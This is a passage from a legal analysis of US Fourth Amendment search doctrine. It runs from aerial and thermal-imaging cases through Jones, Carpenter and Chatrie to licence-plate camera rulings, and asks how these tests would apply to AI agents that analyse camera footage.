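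Three years later the justices disagreed about what makes a view from the air public. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), an officer in a helicopter at 400 feet looked into a greenhouse through gaps in its roof. Four justices found no search because helicopters could lawfully fly at that height. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor cast the fifth vote but rejected their reasoning because aviation rules are written to prevent crashes, not to define privacy. She asked whether the public regularly flew at that height, and assumed it did because Riley had offered no evidence otherwise. In dissent, Justice William Brennan imagined a silent helicopter hovering over a courtyard to find out what people were reading and who had come to dinner. He argued that this would not be a search either under the four justices' approach.

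### The thermal imager

In January 1992, federal agents parked across the street from Danny Kyllo's home in Florence, Oregon, and pointed a thermal imager at it. The device turns infrared radiation into a picture in which warm surfaces look pale. The scan took a few minutes and showed that the garage roof and one wall were unusually hot. The agents used the scan, along with informants' tips and electricity bills, to get a warrant, and found more than 100 marijuana plants growing under lamps.

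The Supreme Court held 5–4 in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that using the imager was a search. Under Justice Antonin Scalia's rule, officers conduct a search when they use technology to learn something about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by going in, "at least where" the technology is not in general public use. The government argued that the imager had detected only heat that had already left the house. Scalia replied that a powerful microphone also picks up only sound that has left a house, and that *Katz* had already rejected that argument. He also dismissed the crudeness of the picture, because every detail inside a home is intimate and even this device might reveal when someone takes her nightly bath.

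Four considerations recur across these six cases: whether the observer was lawfully there, whether a person could have perceived the same thing without the device, whether the target was a home, and how common the device or vantage point was.

| Case | Lawful vantage point? | Perceptible without the device? | Home or its garden? | Device or vantage point common? | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
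| *Lee*, searchlight | Yes, at sea | Yes, by day | No | Not discussed | No |
| *Brown*, flashlight | Yes, roadside | Yes, by day | No | Not discussed | No |
| *Ciraolo*, naked eye from a plane | Yes, 1,000 feet | Yes, from a plane | Yes | Yes, flights were routine | No |
| *Dow*, mapping camera | Yes, 1,200 feet and above | Only in outline | No | Yes, among mapmakers | No |
| *Riley*, naked eye from a helicopter | Yes, 400 feet | Yes, from a helicopter | Yes | Assumed so | No |
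| *Kyllo*, thermal imager | Yes, public street | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The observer was in a lawful position every time, so that cannot explain the different outcomes. Only the thermal imager both revealed something otherwise hidden and was aimed at a home. The mapping camera also recorded more than a person could see, but it was aimed at a factory.

### Flashlight or thermal imager?

Suppose a police officer films a street with an ordinary camera and gives the video to an agent that reads licence plates, puts names to faces and turns lip movements into text.

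An agent that reads one license plate is an easy case. Governments require plates so that people can read them, and anyone on the pavement can do so. The agent only aids lawful looking, as a flashlight does. Reading every plate in a city for a month raises a different problem, closer to the long-term tracking that the Supreme Court considered in *United States v. Jones* (2012).

It is less clear how the test of unaided perception applies to faces. A passer-by can see a stranger's face but cannot learn his name from it, whereas the agent finds the name by comparing the face with labelled photographs. The police could answer that a friend of the man would have recognised him, and that *Ciraolo* allows observers to use special knowledge. But almost everybody has a friend who would recognise them, so a test that allowed any observer would exclude nothing. The remark in *Dow* about identifiable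 faces suggests that the justices considered them more sensitive than pipes and cables. Still, *Kyllo* protects the inside of a home and does little for a man on the pavement. Under these tests, naming one face in the street is probably not a search, although it gives the officer far more information than a flashlight would.

Whether lip-reading counts as a search depends more on the place and the quality of the view. Some people can read lips in good light at close range, and an agent that does no better resembles an officer with unusual training. An agent that can read lips from too far away for any human is closer to the thermal imager. Charles Katz stood in a glass telephone booth where anyone could watch his mouth move. An agent across the road could have recovered the words for which the FBI needed a microphone, using only light that had left the booth. *Kyllo* rejected the argument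 that the imager detected only heat leaving the house, and the same argument should fail for light, especially if the camera points through a kitchen window. Two people talking on an open pavement have a weaker claim to privacy because passers-by might overhear them. But they can see who is close enough to listen, and they have no such warning about a camera 200 metres away.

The police could also argue, for all three uses, that the camera did the observing and the agent only drew conclusions from the video. The justices in *Kyllo* debated this distinction. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, said the officers had only made deductions from the outside of a house, much as a neighbour might on noticing snow melting faster on one roof. He thought it absurd to call their reasoning a search. Scalia agreed that an inference alone is not a search but held that measuring the heat was one. If an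 agent's analysis counts as inference, the only observation is the ordinary video, which the officer was free to take.

This argument works for some of what agents do. The officer in *Brown* inferred drugs from a balloon, and anyone who had seen the balloon could have followed his reasoning. A person can likewise check an agent's reading of a plate by looking at the same frame, or its face match by comparing the video with the photograph. But if an agent recovers speech from movements too small or blurred for any viewer to make out, nobody can check the result by watching. The software is then detecting something, as the imager did, even though it runs after the filming. It seems better to draw the line by whether a person could confirm the result from the same video than by whether the camera or the software did the work.

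Such a line would also affect when the search takes place. In *Dow*, the government said it had not yet significantly enlarged its photographs, and the majority declined to judge them by what they might reveal. That is reasonable for a stored photograph, but officers could film a street innocently and later have an agent use new software to extract far more from the video. If only actual intrusions count, a court should ask whether that later extraction is itself a search.

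An agent can also report much less than it observes. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a sniff by a trained dog is not a search when it reveals only whether drugs are present. Stevens complained that the *Kyllo* rule would forbid a machine that did the same. If police set an agent to report one stolen car and delete every other plate, they could fairly argue that it should be treated like the dog. That argument depends on the deletion, because the camera has still recorded everyone else, and the agent's provider may have a copy.

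### What a visitor may bring to the door

Courts took a different approach when the police brought a dog to somebody's porch. A Miami detective had an unverified tip that Joelis Jardines was growing marijuana at home. He watched the house for 15 minutes but learned nothing because the blinds were down. He then walked up to the door with a colleague and a trained dog. The dog paced about, traced the smell to the base of the front door and sat down to signal its find. The police used that signal to get a warrant and found the plants.

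In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), five of the nine justices held that the visit was a search. The porch counts as part of the home, and the officers had come onto it without the owner's express consent. Scalia's majority opinion accepted that custom gives strangers an implied licence to walk up the path and knock. He observed that Girl Scouts and trick-or-treaters manage to stay within that licence without legal training, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's summary, *Florida v. Jardines*. But the licence did not cover bringing a trained dog to look for evidence. Scalia wrote that most people who found a visitor exploring their front path with a metal detector would call the police.

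A permission can therefore depend on what the visitor brings. A licence covers a specific purpose as well as a particular area, and the dog mattered largely because it showed the purpose of the visit. A neighbour who comes to borrow sugar may bring her poodle, but a drug-detection dog suggests that the visitor has come to search. It is harder to tell why a visitor has brought an AI agent. A courier's glasses may contain an agent that gives directions to the next address, or one that lists everything visible in the hallway, and the person who opens the door cannot tell which.

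Purpose made no difference under the computer access law in *Van Buren* or in *Ciraolo*, where the majority saw no reason for a garden's owner to care why each of two planes flew over at the same height. The porch differs from the sky because the homeowner gives permission to stand there and can limit it to one purpose. An agent that relies on someone's consent should also be limited to the purpose for which it was given. This reasoning could apply beyond the police, since Scalia took the idea of a licence from trespass law, which also covers couriers and neighbours.

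Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the four dissenters, thought the licence limited only where visitors walk, when they come and how long they stay. The dog and its handler had kept to the path and left within a minute or two. He wrote that people have kept dogs for about 12,000 years, yet the majority could not cite a case from any common-law country in which bringing one turned a lawful visit into a trespass. On his view, the licence would not restrict what a visitor's agent does from the path. His historical point is strong, but it does not show what homeowners agree to. Many people who put up with someone delivering a leaflet would object if that person scanned the house.

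The majority's reasoning covers only intrusions onto the property. If the dog had caught the scent from the pavement, there would have been no intrusion, and the judges would have had to return to the tests for devices. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by two others, would also have found a search under the *Kyllo* test. She compared the dog to a stranger on the porch with extremely powerful binoculars. The majority's argument would not cover an agent watching a living room from across the street, but hers probably would.

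### When everyone has the device

The phrase "general public use" drew objections from the start. Stevens pointed out that the majority in *Kyllo* had not explained how much use is general. The manufacturer had made nearly 1,000 units of the imager and at least 4,000 of an earlier model, and anyone could rent one by telephone. He also found the test "somewhat perverse", because privacy is likely to need more protection as intrusive devices become easier to get. Powell had similarly warned in *Dow* that Fourth Amendment rights would gradually decay if they depended on the equipment used.

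Scalia answered that the objection was to earlier decisions such as *Ciraolo*, which had relied on flying being routine. He saw no need to reconsider the point because thermal imaging plainly was not routine. His answer explains where the test came from but doesn't justify it. The test also fits badly with his stated aim of preserving as much privacy from government as people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted, since that amount doesn't fall when shops sell more imagers. The words "at least" leave a future court free to protect homes from common devices too.

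AI agents make the problem worse because software spreads faster than equipment. A company has to build and sell each thermal imager, but it could add lip-reading to millions of phones in one update. If enough residents run a lip-reading agent at their windows, the police can argue that the technology is in general public use and that they no longer need a warrant to point it at a house.

One way to resist this is to define the device narrowly. Alito pointed out in *Jardines* that dogs have long been common in America, and Kagan replied that a drug-detection dog is to a poodle as powerful binoculars are to plain glass. By the same reasoning, lip-reading by agent is not in general use merely because many people have agents. But turning a poodle into a detection dog takes long training, while a general-purpose agent may need only a new instruction. A court would have to ask what people actually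 do with their agents, because it could learn very little from ownership alone.

In *Riley*, O'Connor considered how often the public flew at 400 feet, and she did not think frequent police flights could settle the matter. Applied to agents, her approach would protect a family at its kitchen table as long as people do not commonly read their neighbours' lips, even if many phones could do it. Heavy police use of the technology would not remove that protection. But O'Connor expected the defendant to prove what was common. Brennan thought this unfair, because the state knew more about flying habits than Riley did. A defendant would find it even harder to learn how people use their agents, because the providers hold most of that information. O'Connor's approach also only delays the loss of protection. If hobby drones start flying regularly over back gardens, or neighbours commonly read each other's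 lips, the police may do the same.

Alaska's highest court went further in 2024. State troopers had received a tip about marijuana at John McKelvey's isolated home near Fairbanks, where trees blocked the view from the ground. They flew past at about 600 feet, a quarter to half a mile away according to Alaska Watchman (2024), and photographed the property through a powerful zoom lens. ABA Journal's *Warrant required for overhead zoom lens search* reports that the pictures showed buckets of unidentifiable plants in a greenhouse. An earlier appeal ruling, *John William McKelvey III v. State of Alaska*, records a trooper's testimony that he could see the buckets only through the lens.

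According to EFF, the state argued that all this was ordinary because small planes constantly fly over Alaska and anyone could buy the same camera and lens. The court still required a warrant. *State v. McKelvey*, a case summary (Leary, 2024), explains that the judges feared a "chilling effect" on Alaskans' sense of security if officers could watch private life through such lenses. They based the decision on the state constitution, which protects privacy separately, so courts elsewhere need not follow it. But it shows that judges can protect a home from a device already sold in shops.

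The result resembles an older proposal by Marks (1982), who objected in *Telescopes, Binoculars, and the Fourth Amendment* to police using optical aids to watch what they could not have seen with the naked eye from a proper location. An advantage of such a rule for agents is that it would stay the same however popular agents became. But if it applied everywhere, it would conflict with *Lee*, which approved the use of field glasses, and might require a coastguard to get a warrant before using binoculars. The Alaska decision avoids this problem because it concerns photographs of people's property.

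Two of the five Alaska judges wanted a rule that did not depend on the device. According to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court bars police zoom lens aerial photos*, Chief Justice Peter Maassen would have required a warrant for any targeted surveillance of a home from the air, with or without enhancement. Under that rule, judges would not have to classify each new lens or AI model, but an officer would need a warrant to look deliberately at a garden that any airline passenger could see. The majority's narrower rule seems to have been workable for the police. Alaska's public safety department told the newspaper that its drone programme had followed the same limits since it began almost five years earlier.

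## When do duration, stored records and aggregation change the answer?

The tests for lights, lenses and thermal imagers apply to one observation at a time, so they are little help with a log of thousands of observations, each of which would pass on its own.

The log at the resident's window differs from a glance in four ways that are easy to confuse. It runs for a year, it lets her look back at an evening she paid no attention to at the time, and it covers everyone who passes, including people she has no interest in. Her agent can also combine entries to infer something that no single entry contains, such as an affair or an illness. Surveillance can have some of these features without the others. A detective who follows one man for a month watches for a long time but cannot go back to see what he missed. A shop camera that overwrites its footage every night records every customer but keeps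 the footage for no more than a day.

### Following one car

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), Minnesota officers hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a drum of chloroform that they expected to reach a drug laboratory. They followed the car carrying the drum into Wisconsin, partly by sight and partly by the beeper's signal. They lost both the car and the signal when the driver tried to evade them, but a helicopter picked up the signal near a cabin about an hour later. The Supreme Court held that this tracking was not a search, because a driver on public roads shows his route to anyone who looks. Leroy Knotts, the defendant, warned that this reasoning would let the police watch any citizen around the clock. The Court replied that different principles might apply if "dragnet type law enforcement practices" ever occurred.

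A year later, in *United States v. Karo* (1984), federal agents used a beeper to track a can of ether into private houses. The Court held that monitoring the beeper inside a home was a search, because the agents learned from it that the can was there, which they could not have seen from outside. In both cases, the justices considered whether someone in a lawful position could have seen the same thing, not how much the police learned. The Court later took a similar approach to the thermal imager in *Kyllo*.

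### A month of GPS readings

Antoine Jones ran a nightclub in Washington, and the police suspected him of dealing cocaine. They had a warrant to put a GPS tracker on his wife's Jeep, but they had to do it in the District of Columbia and within ten days. They attached it on the eleventh day, in Maryland, and recorded the Jeep's position for 28 days.

Under *Knotts*, Jones had exposed each trip to the public. But in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington held that he had not exposed the whole month of trips, since no stranger would have seen all of them. Judge Douglas Ginsburg added that the whole can reveal more than its parts. An observer learns little from someone's visit to a gynaecologist, but much more if the same person goes to a shop for baby supplies a few weeks later. This is the mosaic theory, the view that observations that are each lawful can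 together amount to a search. The name comes from national security cases, in which the government had used the same idea to withhold documents that looked harmless separately.

The Supreme Court agreed in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that the tracking was a search, but the justices disagreed about why. Harper's *Escaping Fourth Amendment Doctrine After Jones* calls the decision "as divided as it was strong". Five justices relied on the fact that officers physically attached something to the Jeep, a reason that cannot apply to a camera on a windowsill. Justice Alito, writing for four, thought that short tracking on public streets was acceptable but that four weeks was surely too long for most offences. Justice Sotomayor was one of the five but wrote separately that even brief tracking can reveal a trip to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer, and that the government can store such records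 and mine them for years.

Five justices had therefore accepted, in two separate opinions, that long-term GPS tracking invades privacy even if no one touches the car, and later majority opinions relied on their agreement.

### Records that a company already holds

The police can often learn what they want to know from records a company already has, without watching anyone. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to others. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to a customer's bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), reasoning that the customers had chosen to reveal the information and took the risk that the company would pass it on.

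An AI agent's provider is a third party of this kind whenever it stores what the agent observes. Under the original doctrine, detectives could have obtained the window log from the provider without a warrant. The resident could not have objected, because she had given the provider the log. The neighbour recorded in the log would have had an even weaker claim, having never held it.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) created the first large exception. Police investigating robberies made two wireless carriers hand over records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had used, and one carrier produced 127 days of records. The records located him about 101 times a day, within an area of between one-eighth and four square miles. The Court held 5–4 that obtaining seven days of such records was a search, and it left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would be one.

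Chief Justice John Roberts relied on every feature that the window log shares with these records. The records covered a long enough period to show the whole of a person's movements. The police could look back without having chosen a suspect in advance, and the carriers kept records on everyone. He also rejected the government's argument that the data was harmless because it was rough and officers had to draw inferences from it. On the third-party doctrine, he thought that phone users do not truly share these records, since a phone produces them merely by being on and modern life is hardly possible without one.

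### Chatrie: two hours from a complete record

On 20 May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Footage showed him apparently talking on a phone, but the police could not identify him, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find the phones that were in a given area at a given time. Google had an optional service at the time called Location History, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. It was accurate to around 20 metres and could estimate which floor the phone was on.

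The warrant set out three steps. Google first gave the police anonymous data on every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery, which covered 19 users. Officers chose nine of them and received two hours of each person's movements, inside and outside that radius. They then chose three of the nine and received their names. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery.

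On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining this data was a search. Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, found Google's records more precise than those in *Carpenter* and more personal, because people use their Location History as a journal of where they have been.

The government's main argument was that two hours is too short to reveal much. Kagan rejected what she called a "grace period". Two hours can include a visit to an abortion clinic, and since officers choose the place, they could find out who attended a political rally. She also argued that small intrusions have always counted as searches. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still conducted a search, and the recordings in *Katz* lasted 18 minutes. The government conceded that following someone into a home for two hours would probably be a search, but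 pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that whether something is a search cannot depend on what officers find, because they don't know that in advance.

She also rejected the third-party doctrine. Google had repeatedly urged people to turn the service on, and it warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. She wrote that people do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on a phone. Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor who had filed a brief on the government's side, remarked in *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data* that people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes.

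Justice Neil Gorsuch supplied the sixth vote but would abandon the *Katz* test. He treated the location data as Chatrie's property, one of the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment names. Google's terms had described it as the user's information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. Storing it with Google did not give it away, just as handing car keys to a valet does not give away the car. Dorf on Law's *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine* (2026) objects that a property test would leave much sensitive information unprotected, including web browsing and biometric data. The test would protect people even less when the data is in somebody else's log. The neighbour cannot edit or delete the resident's record of her evenings, so it is hard to call that record her property.

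Alito's dissent first objected that the ruling would not help Chatrie. Courts usually admit evidence if officers relied on a warrant in good faith, and Google had already changed its system in July 2025. On the merits, he argued that Chatrie had chosen to use the service, that two hours is far less than a week, and that the circle was centred on a public place. He compared Google to a travel agency that keeps a record of a client's trips under a contract, and thought the client could not object to a subpoena for that record. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but agreed that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only Alito's argument that the Court should not have decided the case.

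Many other companies hold data similar to Google's, which weakens the point about Google's system. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice lets it collect customers' precise locations and sets no specific limit on how long it may keep them.

The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to consider whether each step had probable cause and was specific enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, thought at least the last two steps were unlawful because officers, not a judge, chose whom to examine more closely. The officers had first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. According to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*,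 a former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have asked the appeals court to find the warrant too broad.

The features on which the judges relied have changed considerably since 1983:

| Decision | Length of watching | Looking back in time | Coverage of everyone | Inference from combined data | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts* | One journey, no concern | No | Left for later | No | No |
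| *Karo* | No | No | No | No | Yes, because of the home |
| *Maynard* | Yes, 28 days | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Jones*, majority | No | No | No | No | Yes, because of the attachment |
| *Jones*, separate opinions | Yes, for Alito | Partly, for Sotomayor | No | Yes, for Sotomayor | Yes |
| *Carpenter* | Yes, seven days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Chatrie* | Rejected as a threshold | Yes | Yes | In support only | Yes |

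The court in *Maynard* and Justice Alito in *Jones* relied mainly on how long the tracking lasted, but the majority in *Chatrie* later relied mainly on the power to look back at anyone's movements. No Supreme Court majority has based a decision solely on what can be inferred from information. That leaves a large gap in the law for AI agents, which could infer something sensitive from a few pieces of lawfully obtained information, such as a parked car, a public post and a receipt, without tracking anyone for long.

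### Does scale now classify the technology?

Kagan wrote that protection does not depend on how much information the police obtain, yet she justified the protection by pointing to a Google database that recorded almost everything. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if the amount of information is irrelevant, the size of Google's records should be irrelevant too.

Her example of the front door doesn't help, because the Fourth Amendment already protects everything inside a home, but under *Knotts* it does not protect a drive along a public road. Gorsuch therefore asked why collecting two hours of Chatrie's movements from Google was a search when an officer could have tailed him for the same two hours without a warrant.

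Scale may now determine which technologies require a warrant. On this reading, once a technology is powerful enough, every use of it counts as a search, however little the police retrieve. Kerr reads the decision this way, saying in a lecture that "what matters is the capability of long-term surveillance," as reported in Stanford Law School's *In Lillick Chair Lecture, Orin Kerr Examines the Fourth Amendment Challenges*. Ludwig (2026) reports that Michael Soyfer of the Institute for Justice, a legal group suing over licence-plate cameras, similarly said the Court was focusing on mass surveillance. Alito complained that all that matters now is whether the police can easily get location data with technology that earlier generations lacked.

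This reading explains why the beeper in *Knotts* still needs no warrant: it follows one object and cannot reveal where that object was earlier. It also lets an officer know before making a request whether she needs a warrant. She may follow a man for two hours without one, but she needs a warrant to have software retrieve the same two hours from a complete record. The software does not inherit her freedom to learn the facts in person, because the system could have supplied them about anyone.

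But the opinion can also be read more narrowly. Phones go into homes and clinics, and Kagan relied on *Karo* to show that tracking people there is a search. She also emphasized that users regard Location History as their own. Perhaps phone records are protected for those reasons, and records from a network that covers only public roads are not, however large the network grows. Her remark that the government would possess "a virtual panopticon" fits the broader reading better. Still, the holding covers only phone location data, so a lower court could adopt the narrower reading without defying the Supreme Court.

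AI agents would be difficult to classify by capability because the same software can read a plate in one photograph or trace a car through a year of them. A court would have to consider the agent together with the data it can reach. An agent with access to a city's archive can reveal far more than one connected to a single camera for one evening, even if an officer asks it only one question. Promising to ask only narrow questions would not help the police, since the Court rejected much the same argument about the two hours. Deleting old footage or denying the agent access to it would help. After Google moved Location History onto users' devices, it said it could no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

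The decision also leaves unclear who was searched. To find 19 phones, Google had to look through its records on hundreds of millions of people. Courts disagree about how much of a search takes place when the government scans a massive database. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Revised Version of "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"* (2025) introduces a draft paper by Kerr on this question. If everyone in the database counts as searched, it is hard to see how any warrant could be specific enough. But if only the people in the results count, an agent could examine the records of a million people and be treated as having searched only three of them.

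### Kerr's objections to the mosaic theory

Kerr had warned about problems of this kind in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). Courts traditionally judge an investigation one step at a time, so an officer can tell whether the next step needs a warrant. Under the mosaic theory, a series of lawful steps becomes a search at some point, and a judge has to find that point afterwards. Kerr asked how long the surveillance must last and which kinds of data count. He also asked which observations to group together if, say, the police use a tracker for a week and a camera for a month, or two agencies each watch for part of the time. He concluded that judges should reject the theory and let legislatures regulate long-term surveillance.

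*Chatrie* protects every minute of phone location data, so duration no longer matters for that data. Kagan used a version of Kerr's objection against the government. She asked whether, if six hours of data were unprotected, an officer could request the morning and then the afternoon, and whether state and federal investigators could each get six hours. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a law firm's analysis, suggests that the decision may end the mosaic theory in practice.

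That goes too far, because although judges no longer have to add up hours of phone data, the danger of a complete picture is still the reason phone data is protected. The Court also said almost nothing about which kinds of data are protected. Alito asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, and noted that card records can reveal visits to a psychiatrist or gifts to a political cause just as location data can. Under *Miller*, the police can still obtain bank records without a warrant. The majority never said it was overruling *Miller*, though Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, thinks *Chatrie* dramatically curtails the third-party doctrine.

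The objection about grouping matters most for agents, but the Court avoided it in Chatrie's case. Google had already assembled his movements in one place, so nobody had to decide whether separate sources formed a whole. An agent could itself combine records from unrelated sources, such as a bank, a shop and a traffic camera. As Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* reports, Kerr said in his 2026 lecture that connecting information used to be considered good police work, and that courts must now decide when a combination becomes a search. They could treat the agent's combined file like Google's database, but then a detective who compiled the same file by hand might also need a warrant.

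### Planes and poles

People carry phones indoors, so the cases about phones do not settle what the police may do with cameras that record only public places. In 2020, Baltimore's police hired a company to fly camera planes over the city in daylight. The cameras photographed around 90% of the city every second, and the company ordinarily kept the images for 45 days. Each person appeared as a single dot, but after a shooting, analysts could follow the dots near the scene backwards and forwards in time.

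The Fourth Circuit held 8–7 in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) that using the aerial images was a search. Each person appeared as a dot that no analyst could recognise, but most people start and end their day at home, so a dot's track could reveal who someone was. Analysts could also compare the tracks with street cameras and plate readers. The dissenters stressed that the planes could not photograph at night, so analysts could not follow one dot from day to day. The majority thought that several daytime tracks were enough to expose someone's habits. Inference from combined data mattered more here than in any of the Supreme Court's cases, because the images alone showed only anonymous dots.

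Weeks later, in *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), the Seventh Circuit reached the opposite result about much longer surveillance. Federal agents had placed three cameras on poles near Travis Tuggle's home in Illinois and recorded the outside of it for about 18 months. The judges found that this was not a search because anyone on the street could have seen what the cameras recorded, and the cameras showed only what happened at one house, not where Tuggle went when he left it. The judges were uneasy about the result but noted that the Supreme Court had never required them to apply the mosaic theory.

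Together, the two decisions suggest that breadth matters more than length. But courts disagree about length. In *People v. Tafoya* (2021), Colorado's Supreme Court held that three months of continuous recording by one pole camera, which could see behind a privacy fence, was a search.

If the police ran the resident's window camera, they would cite *Tuggle*, because the camera watches one stretch of street from one spot and cannot follow anyone round the corner. A hundred such cameras connected to the same agent would be more like the surveillance in Baltimore, because joining their logs would let the police follow people from street to street.

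### Licence-plate networks

Licence-plate readers already work much like that. They photograph passing vehicles and upload the results to a server that the police can search, often across many towns. Officers can also search by description, such as "dark SUV with a damaged rear bumper". Flock Safety is the best-known supplier.

In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, drivers in Virginia challenged a network of more than 170 Flock cameras. A federal judge let the case proceed in 2025, writing that a reasonable person could believe the system violated society's expectations of privacy, according to the Institute for Justice (2025), which represents the drivers. But on 27 January 2026 the court ruled for the city. It reasoned that the cameras do not capture the whole of anyone's movements, according to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*. WHRO's *A federal judge ruled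 Norfolk’s Flock surveillance cameras don’t invade people’s privacy* (2026) reports that the judge also warned that the system could violate people's rights in future.

The drivers appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which decided the Baltimore case and does not appear to have ruled on their appeal by early December 2026. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argued in a brief that the police can combine plate records with other data to identify people. The January ruling also came before *Chatrie*. Counting what the cameras miss made sense when judges were looking for a complete record, but under the broader reading of *Chatrie* they should consider what the network lets the police find out about any driver.

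Trial courts have split since then. Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026), a post by Kerr, describes the first ruling after *Chatrie*, issued in California in September. Police investigating two kidnappings had checked the cameras of two cities and found four photographs of the suspect's car in each city. The judge held that this was not a Fourth Amendment search because so few pictures could not show the suspect's whole path or his private associations.

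In October, Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, disagreed. A deputy had looked up a car, apparently only because it had a California plate, and received a month of data with more than 50 sightings across several states. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that she excluded the evidence and called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance". *Judge rules Flock cameras violate the Fourth Amendment* (Rowe, 2026) describes her view that courts may need to reconsider older precedents as surveillance technology advances. In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found her reasoning unpersuasive and relied on the rule from *Knotts* that drivers on public roads cannot expect their movements to be private.

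If the amount of data retrieved matters, the California and Oklahoma results could both be right, because eight photographs and 50 sightings are different enough. If the networks' capability matters instead, that difference is irrelevant, and the courts should have compared the two networks. The Alabama ruling depends on how much of *Knotts* survives. Legal Theory Blog's *Wrench on Chatrie and the Roberts Court's New Katz* (2026) includes a summary of an article arguing that older decisions now extend to new situations only where their reasoning fits the Supreme Court's recent approach. On that view, *Knotts* is a poor guide to networks, because the justices expressly left dragnet surveillance undecided in 1983.

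Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, sees federal and state decisions moving against the cameras. It seems too early to call this a trend, given the losses in Norfolk and California and the Alabama ruling, which came two weeks after Tokson wrote. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* correctly points out that *Carpenter* did not call conventional cameras into question, but an ordinary security camera does not create a record of every passing car that an officer in another state can look up.

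The law requires drivers to display license plates, so reading a single plate is an easy case. But Coin Center's *Flock is different* argues that this requirement also makes plate readers harder to escape than phone tracking, since a person can leave a phone at home.

Kerr believes judges can be coherent only if they treat the use of plate readers on public roads as always a search or never one. A rule based on the number of cameras would tempt a town to stop just below the limit, and a rule about combining data from different cameras would be hard to apply. Distinguishing live alerts from stored history may be more promising. To get an alert when a stolen car passes, the police must name the car beforehand, much as they had to choose which drum to track in *Knotts*. Searching old records lets them look back at anyone, which worried the Court in both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. Judges would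 still have to decide how old a photograph must be to count as stored history, and after *Chatrie* they would struggle to justify any particular number of hours, though a legislature could simply choose one.

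## Should cheaper observation alone change what is lawful?

A city could always have posted an officer at every junction to write down the number of each passing car. No city could afford to, so no court or legislature had to decide whether it would be lawful. Cameras and AI agents have made that kind of watching cheap, for private people as well as the police. The argument that the fall in cost matters by itself has five steps:

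1. The law leaves people free to do something, such as watch a street from a window.
2. While using that freedom took time, money or effort, people used it sparingly.
3. Legislators and judges therefore had no reason to set a limit.
4. An AI agent removes most of the cost.
5. If the old freedom passes to the agent unchanged, it now covers conduct that nobody ever considered, let alone approved.

This argument is a good reason not to treat the law's silence as approval, but it does not show that the new conduct is wrong. Someone still has to judge the year-long log, and the scholars who use the argument disagree about who that should be.

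### Cost as an unwritten limit

Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, generalized the argument. Laws, prices, social norms and physical obstacles all discourage conduct by making it more burdensome. People create some obstacles on purpose, such as fences. Others, which Surden calls latent structural constraints, result from the limits of existing technology. For example, nobody can see into a closed bag from across the street, so no legislature has needed to forbid it. Legal theorists define many rights by what other people must not do. Surden reasons that an obstacle that reliably prevents the same conduct gives people something very like a right, even if no statute mentions it.

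One of Surden's examples is the paper court file. Court records may contain social security numbers and financial details, and the public could ask to see them. But a searcher had to visit the records office, request the files from a clerk and read through possibly thousands of pages, so few people looked for strangers' details. That protection disappeared when courts put searchable files online. Surden calls such a change a rights-shift and compares it to the repeal of a privacy law, except that no legislature voted for it. People who object can therefore say they want to keep a right they already had, which may be politically easier than asking for a new one.

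A practical obstacle can protect people better than a law because it stops offenders beforehand, whereas a law usually punishes them afterwards. But an obstacle can disappear within a few years. In 2007, Surden cited sequencing someone's DNA without permission as conduct that only its expense prevented, and companies now sell sequencing to consumers.

Surden suggests that policymakers ask which cost a new technology lowers, what unwanted conduct that cost prevented, and what else could prevent it. For the window camera, the cost was the resident's attention, since hardly anyone would give up a year of evenings to learn when a neighbour came home. A limit on how long she may keep the log could prevent some of the same conduct. But Surden leaves it to policymakers to decide which conduct is unwanted. A resident who thinks that people on a public street should expect others to notice and remember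 them could accept his account of cost and still see no need for a limit.

### Public records that are hard to find

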